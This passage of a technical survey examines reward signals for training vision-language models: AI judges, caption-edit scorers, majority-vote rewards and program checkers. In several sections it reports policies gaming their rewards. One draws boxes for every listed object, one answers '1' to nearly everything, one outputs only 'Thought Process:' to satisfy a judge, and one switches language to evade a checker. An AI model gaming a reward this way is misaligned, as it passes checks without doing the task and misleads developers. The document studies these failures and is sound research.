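GPT-5.4 showed the same weakness, with its rejection of wrong answers falling from 35.4 to 27.1 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when these came with explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5 to 67.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1 to 38.5 percent, though GPT-5.6 Luna started low and became more accepting on a separate dataset. The best judges therefore no longer ignore images almost entirely, but most of them still give a wrong answer too much credit for a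 good explanation.

### What a training reward inherits

How much these faults harm training depends on whether they affect all the answers in a group equally. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all eight answers does no damage. But leniency towards only some of them can have a large effect, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers misread the bookshop chart, and the judge gives 0.05 to the four with convincing explanations and 0 to the rest. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update is as strong as if the judge had given those four answers 1 instead of 0.05.

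A preference for informativeness has this uneven effect whenever some answers admit that a detail isn't visible and others invent one. Based on GPT-4o's results on such pairs, a judge would choose the answer with the invented detail about three times in four, and training would teach the policy to stop admitting what it can't see. This is an inference, because Zou and colleagues did not train a policy with their judges. The closest direct evidence is Li and colleagues' Best-of-64 test, where selecting answers with a reward model that had text shortcuts gave worse results than not selecting at all.

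The instability that Omar and colleagues found should do less harm than a consistent preference for convincing text, provided the changes are random and cancel out, as randomly flipped preference labels do. With a consistent preference, the policy can learn to write convincing text without using the image.

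## Reward models without human labels, and what benchmark scores predict

Reward models learn text shortcuts when the rejected answers in their training data differ from the preferred ones in wording as well as in accuracy. Developers who write the rejected answers can control how much the wording differs. They also don't need annotators to compare the answers, because they already know which one they made wrong.

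### A scorer trained on edited captions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used a program to alter human-written image captions and paired each original with its altered version. For example, the program might change a red fence to a blue one. Both versions then have the same author, length and style, so only the image shows which is right. About two thirds of the pairs swap words in this way, mostly for colour, number or position. In the rest, the program shuffles and drops sentences, splices in the end of another caption, or substitutes another image's caption. It produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

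They left the VLM, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and trained only a small scorer on one of its middle layers. That layer represents each token t of an answer as a list of numbers, h_t, which also carries information from the image and question. The scorer averages these lists over the answer and takes a weighted sum:

$$s(I,x,y) = w^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t\Big)$$

Training changes only the weights w, and the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 of them. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss and compares every real caption in a batch of eight with every altered one. Of these 64 comparisons, 8 pair a real caption with its own altered copy, and the other 56 pair it with an altered caption from a different image.

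The choice of layer greatly affected accuracy. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a scorer six layers below the top was 5.8 points more accurate than one on the last layer. Li and colleagues chose the layer by accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, so the method uses some human preference labels, though not to train the weights.

### How the wrong answers shape the reward

If the scorer could represent any function, the best score for the comparisons between images would be

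$$s^*(I,x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid I,x)}{q(y \mid I,x)} + C$$

where p is how common the answer is among real captions of the image, q is how common it is among the wrong answers used in training, β is a scaling constant and C is another constant. A high score therefore means that an answer is unlike the wrong answers in the training data.

Suppose every wrong answer used to train the scorer is the caption of some other image. Suppose also that 90 percent of captions are accurate whatever their subject, that 1 percent of all captions are about horses, and that every caption of this image is about horses. Accurate horse captions then make up 90 percent of this image's captions and 0.9 percent of all captions, a ratio of 100. Inaccurate horse captions make up 10 percent of this image's captions and 0.1 percent of all captions, which is also a ratio of 100. Because the two ratios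 are equal, the scorer learns only whether a caption matches the image's topic, not whether it is accurate.

Now suppose each wrong answer instead turns an accurate horse caption into an inaccurate one, or the reverse. The original is accurate 90 percent of the time, so with β at 1 the best-fitting gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in favour of accuracy. Training can therefore still favour accuracy when the real captions contain mistakes, as long as they are right more often than their edited copies.

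Captions of different images also differ in length and style, and a model can use those differences. When Li and colleagues trained a model only on such pairs, it reached 99 percent accuracy on pairs of the same kind but 55.9 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3. In another test, they trained a model on pairs of captions for the same image, with the preferred caption written by a person and the rejected one by Qwen3-VL. That model scored 36 percent on the benchmark, far worse than guessing. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both answers.

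### Ahead of GPT-4o, behind its own backbone

The scorer built on the 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.4 percent on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o.

| VL-RewardBench pairs | Share of benchmark | 32B scorer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 60% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Reasoning | 25% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| General | 15% | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| All pairs | 100% | 72.4% | 65.8% |

The scorer leads only on hallucination pairs, which most resemble its training data because one answer describes something that isn't in the image. Its lead shrinks to 2.5 points when the three types of pairs have equal weight. Chen and colleagues list Skywork-VL-Reward, a conventionally trained 7-billion-parameter reward model, at 73.0 percent on all pairs and 68.8 percent with equal weights, where the scorer gets 64.9 percent.

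On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the same 32B model averaged 64.6 percent over the four tasks as an ordinary judge that writes a verdict, compared with 59.9 percent for the scorer and 59.7 percent for GPT-4o. The scorer evidently doesn't use all of its backbone's ability to judge answers, although three of the four tasks involve generated images, which are very different from caption edits. But like other scalar models, the scorer takes less compute to run.

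### What a benchmark score predicts

The main evidence that a good benchmark score means a useful reward comes from the VL-RewardBench paper itself. Li and colleagues had six judges each pick the best of eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Judges with higher benchmark scores generally picked better answers. The correlation was 0.946 when Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the answers and 0.914 when LLaVA-OneVision-7B did. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7 to 52.5 percent.

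With only six judges, a measured correlation of 0.914 is compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.99. MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs, so the two tests overlap. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for text-only reward models, notes that such correlations depend on which downstream tasks one chooses.

Caption-edit scorers with nearly the same score on one benchmark can differ on parts of another. Li, Fan and colleagues used CLIP, an older model that rates how well a text fits an image, to sort the edited pairs by how far the edit lowered the rating. They trained one 2B scorer on the quarter with the smallest drops and another on the quarter with the largest. On the five Multimodal RewardBench categories they consider informative, the small-drop scorer got 59.7 percent and the large-drop scorer 60.3 percent. On VL-RewardBench, the large-drop scorer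 did better on hallucination pairs (78.4 percent against 72.0) but worse on reasoning pairs (56.8 percent against 63.4). The two sets of edits also differ in position, because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, so later edits don't change its rating.

An overall score can even put two scorers in the wrong order. On Multimodal RewardBench, the 2B scorer leads the 8B scorer overall, by 70.8 to 65.9 percent, but the 8B scorer leads by 65.8 to 60.2 on the five informative categories. The reversal comes from the safety category, where the 2B scorer got 99.8 percent and the 8B scorer 18.7, after the same kind of training. The preferred answers in this category are evidently short. The 2B scorer tended to give higher scores to shorter answers (a correlation of −0.57 between score and length), and the 8B scorer to longer ones (+0.44).

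Best-of-N selection tests a scorer's usefulness more directly. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about photographs, and its most common answer was right 66.8 percent of the time. Using the 2B scorer to choose among the answers raised accuracy to 77.6 percent. Using the 8B scorer raised it to only 74.0 percent, although that scorer does slightly better on VL-RewardBench. Choosing the answer to which an untrained 2B model gave the highest probability reached 76.0 percent, which is not statistically different from the 2B scorer's result, even though the untrained model scores only 56.9 percent on VL-RewardBench, ten points below the 2B scorer. On MathVista and MMMU, where the most common answer is more reliable, choosing it beat using the scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

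These results are consistent with the earlier correlation. GPT-4o and a weak open judge differ so much in ability that most tests would rank them the same way, whereas the scorers are close in ability, so the type of comparison matters more. A benchmark can therefore rule out a poor reward model, but to choose between good ones, a developer has to test them on answers from the policy they will score.

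### Training the scorer on the policy's own errors

Selecting captions was harder than selecting answers to questions. When the 8B scorer chose from 16 captions, its choice named an absent object 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over four tests, compared with 37.1 percent for the generating models' default captions. A perfect selector would have reached 7.7 percent. The scorers ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93 percent of the time, but the difference in score was small compared with the spread among 16 real captions, which vary in many other ways.

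Li, Fan and colleagues therefore replaced the edited captions with 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, each with one good and one bad answer. For mathematics and knowledge questions, they used known answers to decide which was better. For captions, they used CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption names with the objects people have marked in the photograph.

The retrained 2B scorer lowered the share of captions mentioning an absent object to about 32 percent, 5.1 points below the default captions. A version trained without any pairs from one of the two caption sets still lowered the share by 4.1 points on that set. The retrained scorer's accuracy fell from 67.9 to 61.5 percent on VL-RewardBench, and from 76.9 to 68.8 percent on the hallucination pairs. It had become better at finding this policy's hallucinations but worse at judging those in the benchmark's answers. The drop is avoidable,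 at least on the benchmark as a whole. A 4B scorer already trained on the edited captions rose from 68.0 to 69.0 percent when its training was continued instead of started afresh.

CHAIR was used both to label the training captions and to measure the result, so the improvement shows only that the scorer learned to prefer captions with better CHAIR scores. CHAIR covers a fixed list of common objects and does not detect false colours, counts or positions. A scorer can also do well on it by choosing less detailed captions. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest POPE's yes/no questions as an independent check.

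Better selection also did not clearly lead to better training. Training the 2B policy with DPO on pairs of its own answers reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image from 44.6 percent to 41.4 percent with the verified labels and 39.0 percent with an 8B scorer's choices. Random labels reduced it to 41.2 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing which answer was better.

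### Judges that train on their own output

A judge that writes out its reasoning needs example judgments as well as pairs. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, had Llama-3.2-11B produce both:

1. For captions and other long answers, the model writes an answer and then a version with deliberate errors. For questions with short answers, it answers 16 times. Its most common answer counts as the better one if at least five samples agree, and a different answer, picked at random, counts as the worse one.
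2. The model judges each pair in both orders. The researchers keep its reasoning only if it picks the intended answer both times.
3. They fine-tune the model on the reasoning they kept and repeat the process with the improved judge.

Over four rounds, the share of data that passed the filter rose from 19 to 43 percent, and the judge's average on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3 to 53.8 percent, level with Llama-3.2-90B but well behind GPT-4o's 62.4. Progress was uneven. Accuracy on hallucination pairs fell from 52.9 percent after the second round to 42.6 after the third, then rose to 51.4 after the fourth. Lin and colleagues stopped when benchmark scores levelled off, so the human labels behind those scores influenced which version they kept.

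On Multimodal RewardBench, average accuracy rose only from 49.9 to 53.9 percent. Accuracy on safety stayed near 32 percent because the synthetic data contained no harmful answers. On one set of captions for unusually varied photographs, accuracy fell from 58 to 52 percent.

A judge may also be able to recognise some of the altered answers without seeing the image. In the published example, glass towers that reflect afternoon sunlight become brick buildings that absorb evening moonlight. A judge could reject that sentence just because it is odd.

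Lin and colleagues also tried using the datasets' correct answers instead of the most common ones, and got worse judges. This was partly because more of the majority-vote pairs passed the filter, leaving more training data, but a gap remained when they equalised the amounts. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for a bad reason, such as its style, and the filter then keeps the bad reasoning. This result concerns training a judge, where a wrong majority answer only adds a bad example, and a wrong majority does more damage when the vote itself is the policy's reward.

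### Majority vote as the reward

A majority-vote reward treats the policy's most common answer as if it were the known answer. In the form that *TTVS* (2026) gives, the policy answers a question N times, and each answer a_i gets

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad y^* = \text{the most common of } a_1,\dots,a_N$$

Because this reward needs no labels, the policy can train on the questions it has to answer. *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* (2025) combined the reward with GRPO for reasoning about images and reported results competitive with supervised training.

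*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) made the reward for an answer proportional to the share of samples that gave the same answer, and added a penalty for varied answers. Training on 20 unlabelled images from each dataset raised accuracy by an average of 24.6 points on image recognition and 10.0 on questions about images. Twenty images are too few to teach much about a dataset, and Singh and colleagues think the training brings out abilities the model already had. The recognition tasks were multiple-choice, so the prompt always included the correct label.

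Their comparison of rewards is harder to interpret. Training with plain majority vote lowered InternVL2.5-4B's accuracy on four of five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 4.0 points. Adding the penalty to the vote-share reward raised accuracy on AI2D, a test with diagrams, from 53.1 to 61.1 percent. But the penalty is the same for every answer in a group, so GRPO should cancel it, as Esmaeilkhani and Latecki point out in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026). The penalty alone should therefore produce no reward-driven update, but Singh and colleagues report that it raised all five scores, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Either their code departs from the formula or the results vary considerably from run to run.

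### When the vote reinforces a shared error

Suppose five of eight answers to the bookshop question misread the 2024 bar and give 20,000, while three give the correct 15,000. Majority voting rewards the five wrong answers. Under GRPO, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29, so training makes the correct answer less likely. Using each answer's vote share as its reward gives 0.625 for the wrong answers and 0.375 for the correct ones, which GRPO rescales to the same advantages. The wrong answer will probably have a larger majority on the next attempt.

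Esmaeilkhani and Latecki derive a general condition for a simplified version of the update. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of a correct answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,c)}{\operatorname{Std}(r)}$$

Accuracy therefore rises only if correct answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If there are two possible answers and the correct one has share p, the covariance between correctness and a vote-share reward is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so training makes the more common answer even more common, whether or not it is correct.

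When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If the model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the correct answer wins about 27 percent of votes with 9 samples and about 2 percent with 101. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a text model trained on majority-vote labels for competition mathematics problems that it almost never solved. Its answers became nearly unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

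The reward can keep rising while accuracy collapses. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small text model learned to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 as its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, roughly the share of questions whose correct answer was "1". The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the same pattern of early improvement followed by collapse.

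Vision-language models show the effect too. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers about 250 charts. For chart types where the majority answer was wrong before training, notably scatter plots, the model became more likely to repeat the wrong answer, though the size of the effect varied.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found a larger effect when they asked models to name the main object in a picture without giving options. Shown a hummingbird, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "bird" in 21 of 32 samples and "hummingbird" in 4. After training with Singh and colleagues' reward, it answered "bird" in all 32. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, accuracy fell from 26.2 to 16.2 percent. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 samples fell from 61.5 to 36.6 percent, so the training had also removed correct answers that a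 better scorer could have picked. Part of this loss comes from answers that are true but too general, since the strict scoring counts "bird" as wrong for a hummingbird.

Wrong majority votes don't always harm training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that text models trained on majority votes often came to correctly answer new problems that their majority had gotten wrong. This happened about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. The paper's explanation is that training on any one question accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and training on other questions accounts for the rest. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when their errors push the model in the same direction. Training on true answers still did better in the end.

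This helps to explain why some runs collapse. Updates from unrelated arithmetic errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel. But when the model answers "1" to everything, or names a broad category instead of a species, it repeats the same error on many questions, and the updates add up. Misreading a whole type of chart would have the same effect. *TTRSD* (2026) votes over several views of each image, which can remove errors that depend on the view, but it lists as a limitation that all the views may share an error.

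### Adding a trained judge to the vote

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's remedy is a judge that can overrule the vote. It is the same VLM with a small set of added weights, and it sees the image, the question and one proposed answer a. The reward combines its odds that the answer is correct with the answer's vote share f(a):

$$z(a) = \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid I,x,a)}{P(\text{no} \mid I,x,a)} + w\log f(a), \qquad r(a) = \frac{e^{z(a)}}{\sum_b e^{z(b)}}$$

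With w at 1, "hummingbird" earns a higher reward than "bird" if the judge's odds for "hummingbird" are more than 21/4 (5.25) times its odds for "bird". For example, if the judge gives "hummingbird" a 90 percent chance of being correct (odds of 9) and "bird" a 50 percent chance (odds of 1), "hummingbird" earns the higher reward by a ratio of 36 to 21.

With this reward, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 26.2 to 36.9 percent. The method beat every vote-based reward in the comparison on all six recognition tests and all eight sets of questions about images, for both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. As a control, another training run shuffled the judge's scores among the answers to each question. It reached 51.8 percent accuracy on OCR-VQA, which asks about book covers, compared with 74.3 percent with unshuffled scores and 52.6 percent before training. The benefit therefore depends on which answers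 the judge scores highly.

Training also improved results more than selecting among the original model's answers could. On OCR-VQA, the original model's 32 samples included a correct answer for only 64.6 percent of questions, which is the highest accuracy any selector could reach with those samples.

The judge still needs labels, but they mark answers as right or wrong and come from other images. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used 32,000 labelled photographs for recognition, and up to 2,000 questions from each of 15 datasets for questions about images. Accuracy on ChartQA rose from 65.2 to 85.9 percent without any ChartQA labels, but the judge had trained on three other datasets of charts and plots. A developer with such labels could also fine-tune the policy on them directly. In a comparison on six tests, the judge's reward worked better on five, by 2.1 to 8.3 points, and direct fine-tuning worked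 slightly better on OCR-VQA, a dataset the judge had trained on.

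## Rewards checked by a program

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's judge has to estimate whether an answer is correct. If a dataset already contains the correct answer, a short program can compare the two at almost no cost. The comparison depends on the form of the answer. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, trained VLMs on 600,000 questions from 59 datasets and needed ten different reward functions. The most common checks are these:

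| Check | What the program compares | Reward | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The chosen letter and the correct one | 1 or 0 | Accepts lucky guesses |
| Number or formula | Two values, after parsing | 1 if they are equal or close enough, otherwise 0 | Rejects unusual notation, or accepts wrong values that are close |
| Text similarity | A transcription and the true text | Falls with each wrong character | Barely penalises a small slip that changes the meaning |
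| Count | Two whole numbers | 1 or 0, or partial credit for a near miss | Accepts the right total from the wrong objects |
| Box overlap | A predicted rectangle and the true one | Share of overlap, often with a minimum | Accepts loose boxes, or rejects nearly everything |
| Point in region | A point and the true rectangle | 1 if the point is inside, otherwise 0 | Accepts background inside the rectangle |
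| Format | The response and the required layout | 1 or 0, or partial credit | Rewards wrong answers in the right layout |

### Matching text and numbers

The program first has to find the answer in the response, so developers tell the model to put it in a marked place. For numbers, Sarch and colleagues use Math-Verify, an open-source library that converts the model's answer and the reference answer into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, so it can match "1/2" with "0.5". *One RL to See Them All* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the same library for mathematics, charts, counting and reading text in images.

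Chart questions often need a tolerance, because nobody can read a bar's height exactly. But a tolerance of 5 percent also accepts 2023 when the correct answer is the year 2024, since the two differ by only 0.05 percent. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with a tolerance of 0.01 percent. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more. In the bookshop example, it would accept 15,001.

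Exact matching gives a long transcription no reward if a single comma is wrong. A similarity score instead counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. If a receipt shows "$15,000" and the model outputs "$16,000", one of seven characters is wrong and the score is 0.86, although the amount is off by $1,000.

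### Boxes and points

Some tasks ask the model where an object is, and it answers by writing the coordinates of a rectangle. The usual measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(\hat b, b) = \frac{\text{area}(\hat b \cap b)}{\text{area}(\hat b \cup b)}$$

If two 10-by-10 boxes are offset horizontally by 5 units, they share an area of 50 and together cover 150, so their IoU is one third. Many rewards require an IoU of at least 0.5, which allows a shift of up to 3.3 units. A threshold of 0.99 allows only 0.05 units.

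When there are several objects, the program must match the predicted boxes to the true ones. *VisionReasoner* (2025) pairs them one to one and adds 1/max(N, K) to the reward for each pair with an IoU above 0.5, where N is the number of true boxes and K the number of predicted ones. If the model finds both of two objects but also draws two unnecessary boxes, the reward is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

When a model is trained to click on a button in a screenshot, the program checks only whether the click lands inside the rectangle that marks the button's correct location. This works well for buttons, which fill their rectangles. But the rectangle around a fishing rod held at an angle is mostly background, so a click that misses the rod can still earn the full reward.

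### Partial credit

If eight predicted boxes have IoUs between 0.05 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.5 gives them all zero reward, and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Using the IoU itself as the reward produces an update, but it reinforces a box that misses most of the object, possibly as strongly as it would a correct one.

Ma and colleagues compared IoU thresholds for rewarding boxes. A box earned its IoU as the reward if that IoU reached the threshold, and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse, which they attribute to many coarse boxes earning similar rewards. With 0.99, training was more stable but much slower. The best balance came from a threshold of 0.85 for the first 10 percent of training, 0.95 for the next 15 percent and 0.99 after that.

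Partial credit can also reward guessing. Suppose a counting reward is 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of zero, and the true counts are spread evenly from 1 to 5. A policy that always answers "3", regardless of the image, averages 0.57, more than any other fixed answer would. Under exact matching, every fixed answer from 1 to 5 averages 0.20, so the reward doesn't favor one over another.

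### Format rewards

Sarch and colleagues weight answer accuracy at 0.8 and format at 0.2, and subtract a penalty for very long responses. Even a small weight on format can have a large effect under GRPO. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one also has the wrong format, the other seven get 0.2 and that one gets 0. Their advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if seven answers had been correct and one wrong.

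This effect disappears once every answer has the right format, because the term is then equal across the group. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Reason*, saw their format reward level off early in training. Their model first marks the relevant region of the image and then answers, and its reward is

$$R = \min\{1,\; r_{\text{acc}} + (1-r_{\text{acc}})(0.03\, r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{region}})\}$$

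A correct answer earns 1 regardless of its format or the region the model marked, so the extra terms help to rank only wrong answers.

### VLM-R1: learning to locate objects

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on a box reward with supervised training on two tasks, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In referring expression comprehension, the model reads a description and draws one box around the object it describes. The reward is the IoU, with no threshold, plus 1 if the output follows the required format. In open-vocabulary detection, the model receives a list of things to find, some of which are not in the image, and must draw a labelled box around every instance.

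The detection reward starts from mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that combines how many of the predicted boxes are right with how many of the true objects the model found, averaged over the categories. Shen and colleagues multiply it by a penalty for drawing too many boxes:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \min\Big(1, \frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{predicted}}}\Big)\cdot \text{mAP}$$

where the two L's are the numbers of true and predicted boxes.

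| Test | Before training | Supervised training | Training with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (referring, familiar) | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| RefCOCO+ (referring, familiar) | 82.0 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| RefCOCOg (referring, familiar) | 86.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| LISA-Grounding (referring, unfamiliar) | 56.5 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| COCO subset (detection, unfamiliar) | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| OVDEval (detection, unfamiliar) | 25.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 |

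Like the training data, the familiar referring tests describe objects by appearance or position. LISA-Grounding requires outside knowledge, such as how to recognise a goalkeeper. Training with the reward beat supervised training by about 1 to 2 points on the familiar tests and 8 points on LISA-Grounding.

Most of the improvement on LISA-Grounding came in the first 100 of the 600 training steps. By then the model had reached 61.8, but its scores on the familiar tests had barely changed, so it was probably not yet much better at drawing boxes. The reward-trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, whereas the supervised data contained boxes but no reasoning to imitate. As with the chart experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, practice at reasoning may explain much of the difference.

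The detection gains were uneven. On OVDEval, the reward-trained model became much better at finding celebrities (from 13.2 to 55.0) and landmarks (from 21.3 to 47.9), and also improved on relationships between objects. It got worse on position, material and negation. Its position score fell from 47.9 before training to 42.9. Shen and colleagues highlight its 9-point lead over supervised training on position, but it led only because supervised training lowered the score more.

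### Drawing boxes for everything

Without the penalty for extra boxes, the detection reward made the model worse than it had been before training. The standard program for computing mAP on COCO skips any category that does not appear in the image's true labels. If a picture contains a dog but no cat, a box labelled "cat" does not lower the score. Every prompt listed some categories that were not in the picture, so the policy learned to draw boxes for everything on the list, often several times, and its responses became extremely long.

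| Detection reward | COCO subset | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the penalty | 21.1 | 31.0 |

Suppose an image contains two of the listed objects and the model detects both, then adds six boxes for absent ones. Its mAP is still 1, but the penalty multiplies the reward by 2/8, reducing it to 0.25. With the penalty, the model began to identify which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

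The penalty depends on the number of boxes, not on which ones are wrong. If the model misses a real object, it can add a box for an absent one without being penalized, because the total still doesn't exceed the true number of objects.

### When every answer fails

With a threshold, the policy learns nothing from images on which all of its boxes are poor. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Failure to Feedback* by having the model revise a failed attempt. In their example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B draws eight boxes, and the best has an IoU of 0.15. They then show the model one of these answers and ask it to reconsider, without telling it where the object is. The best of eight revisions reaches 0.75, so the group now contains a success to reinforce.

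During training, the model writes one initial answer to each question and then a group of revisions. The program gives each answer a cost Φ, which averages the missing overlap (1 − IoU) with the distances of the box and a marked point from their true positions. The improvement of revision i over the initial answer is

$$\Delta_i = \max\Big(0, \frac{\Phi_{\text{initial}} - \Phi_i}{\Phi_{\text{initial}}}\Big)$$

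The method adds 5Δ to the usual accuracy and format rewards, then multiplies the advantage by 1 + Δ. If a revision lowers the initial cost from 0.6 to 0.3, Δ is 0.5, which adds 2.5 to the reward and makes the update 1.5 times as strong.

On ReasonSeg, a test of locating objects from indirect descriptions, the score rose from 62.5 with ordinary GRPO to 65.0 with revisions, and to 67.0 when the improvement term Δ was added. At test time the model answers once, without revising. All revisions in a group share the same initial answer, so Δ also gives partial credit for revisions that are closer to the target. Liu and colleagues did not test that partial credit without revisions, so it is unclear how much of the two-point gain from Δ depends on revising.

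### Correct answers marked wrong

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects. Suppose two of eight answers are correct but the checker accepts only one. The rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73, so training makes a correct answer less likely.

Xin measured how easily checkers reject correct answers by rewriting known answers without changing their meaning. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. With Math-Verify's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the rejections, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Models produce such variants less often than the test does, so these figures don't measure error rates in training.

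*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested rule-based checkers on real responses to text-only mathematics problems. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they also rejected 14 percent of correct answers. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more complicated forms.

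The effect on training depends on whether the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that random errors multiply the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by

$$J = 1 - \rho_{+} - \rho_{-}$$

where ρ₊ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ₋ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Rejecting 14 percent and accepting no wrong answers gives a J of 0.86, which mostly slows learning. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

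The policy can adapt to a checker's errors when they depend on how an answer is worded. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker rejected answers written in English, so the policy switched to Chinese. That policy still solves the problem, but it is more dangerous if a certain wording makes the checker accept a wrong answer.

Developers can avoid many false negatives by choosing questions whose answers are easy to compare. Sarch and colleagues used a language model to put known answers into a standard form, and for most tasks they discarded questions with several valid answers or with answers that had to be compared by meaning. This makes the reward more reliable, but the model then trains mainly on questions whose answers a program can easily check.

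### Guesses marked right

Multiple-choice questions avoid most problems with matching answers but let the policy earn rewards by guessing. With four options, a random guess is right about a quarter of the time, so the usual filter for moderate difficulty would tend to keep questions that the policy can only guess at. Sarch and colleagues discarded datasets of two-option questions for this reason.

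The answer options can also give clues. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), models answering questions about videos kept about half of their accuracy without the video. Much of that accuracy came from chance, but the models also kept 29 percent of their above-chance accuracy.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Multiple Choice* that training on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice scores but lowered accuracy on open-ended questions. When they rewrote 20,000 of the questions without options and trained Qwen2.5-VL on those, open-ended accuracy was about six points higher than with multiple-choice training, and multiple-choice scores were no lower. Guessing doesn't explain all of the difference between the two formats, because options also help in legitimate ways, such as showing how precise an answer should be.

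### Using a language model to compare answers

Matching is a problem again with open-ended questions, since "a seagull" and "gull" may both be right. A developer can ask a language model whether the response means the same as the known answer. This is a much narrower job than that of the AI judges in earlier sections, because the known answer defines what is correct and the model only has to compare two short texts, without needing the image.

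For captions and other open-ended requests, Sarch and colleagues use a language model, Qwen3-32B, to score the response from 1 to 10, sometimes without a reference answer. The model's own preferences therefore become part of the reward. It doesn't receive the image, so without a reference answer it can't check whether a caption is true.

Checkers can make mistakes even when they only have to judge whether an answer is correct. On one set of mathematics answers in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

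Huang and colleagues therefore used the rules first and had a small language model check only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised the policy's average on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 percent and made training take about 26 percent longer. When they fine-tuned the same small model to compare answers, it became more accurate on a fixed set of responses but worse as a reward. The policy's average was 55.6 percent, because it had learned to produce patterns that the fine-tuned model wrongly accepted. In another run from the survey, the judge accepted the bare phrase "Thought Process:", and 94 percent of the policy's outputs ended up as only that phrase. All of these experiments used text-only problems, but comparing answers involves only text even when the question is about an image.

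### How the answer was reached

Even a perfect comparison of final answers would accept the bookshop response that misread both bars, because its final answer was correct. Liu and colleagues show a similar multiple-choice response that rules out the wrong options for bad reasons but still picks the correct letter. A policy can even earn rewards when trained without the images, as the next section describes.

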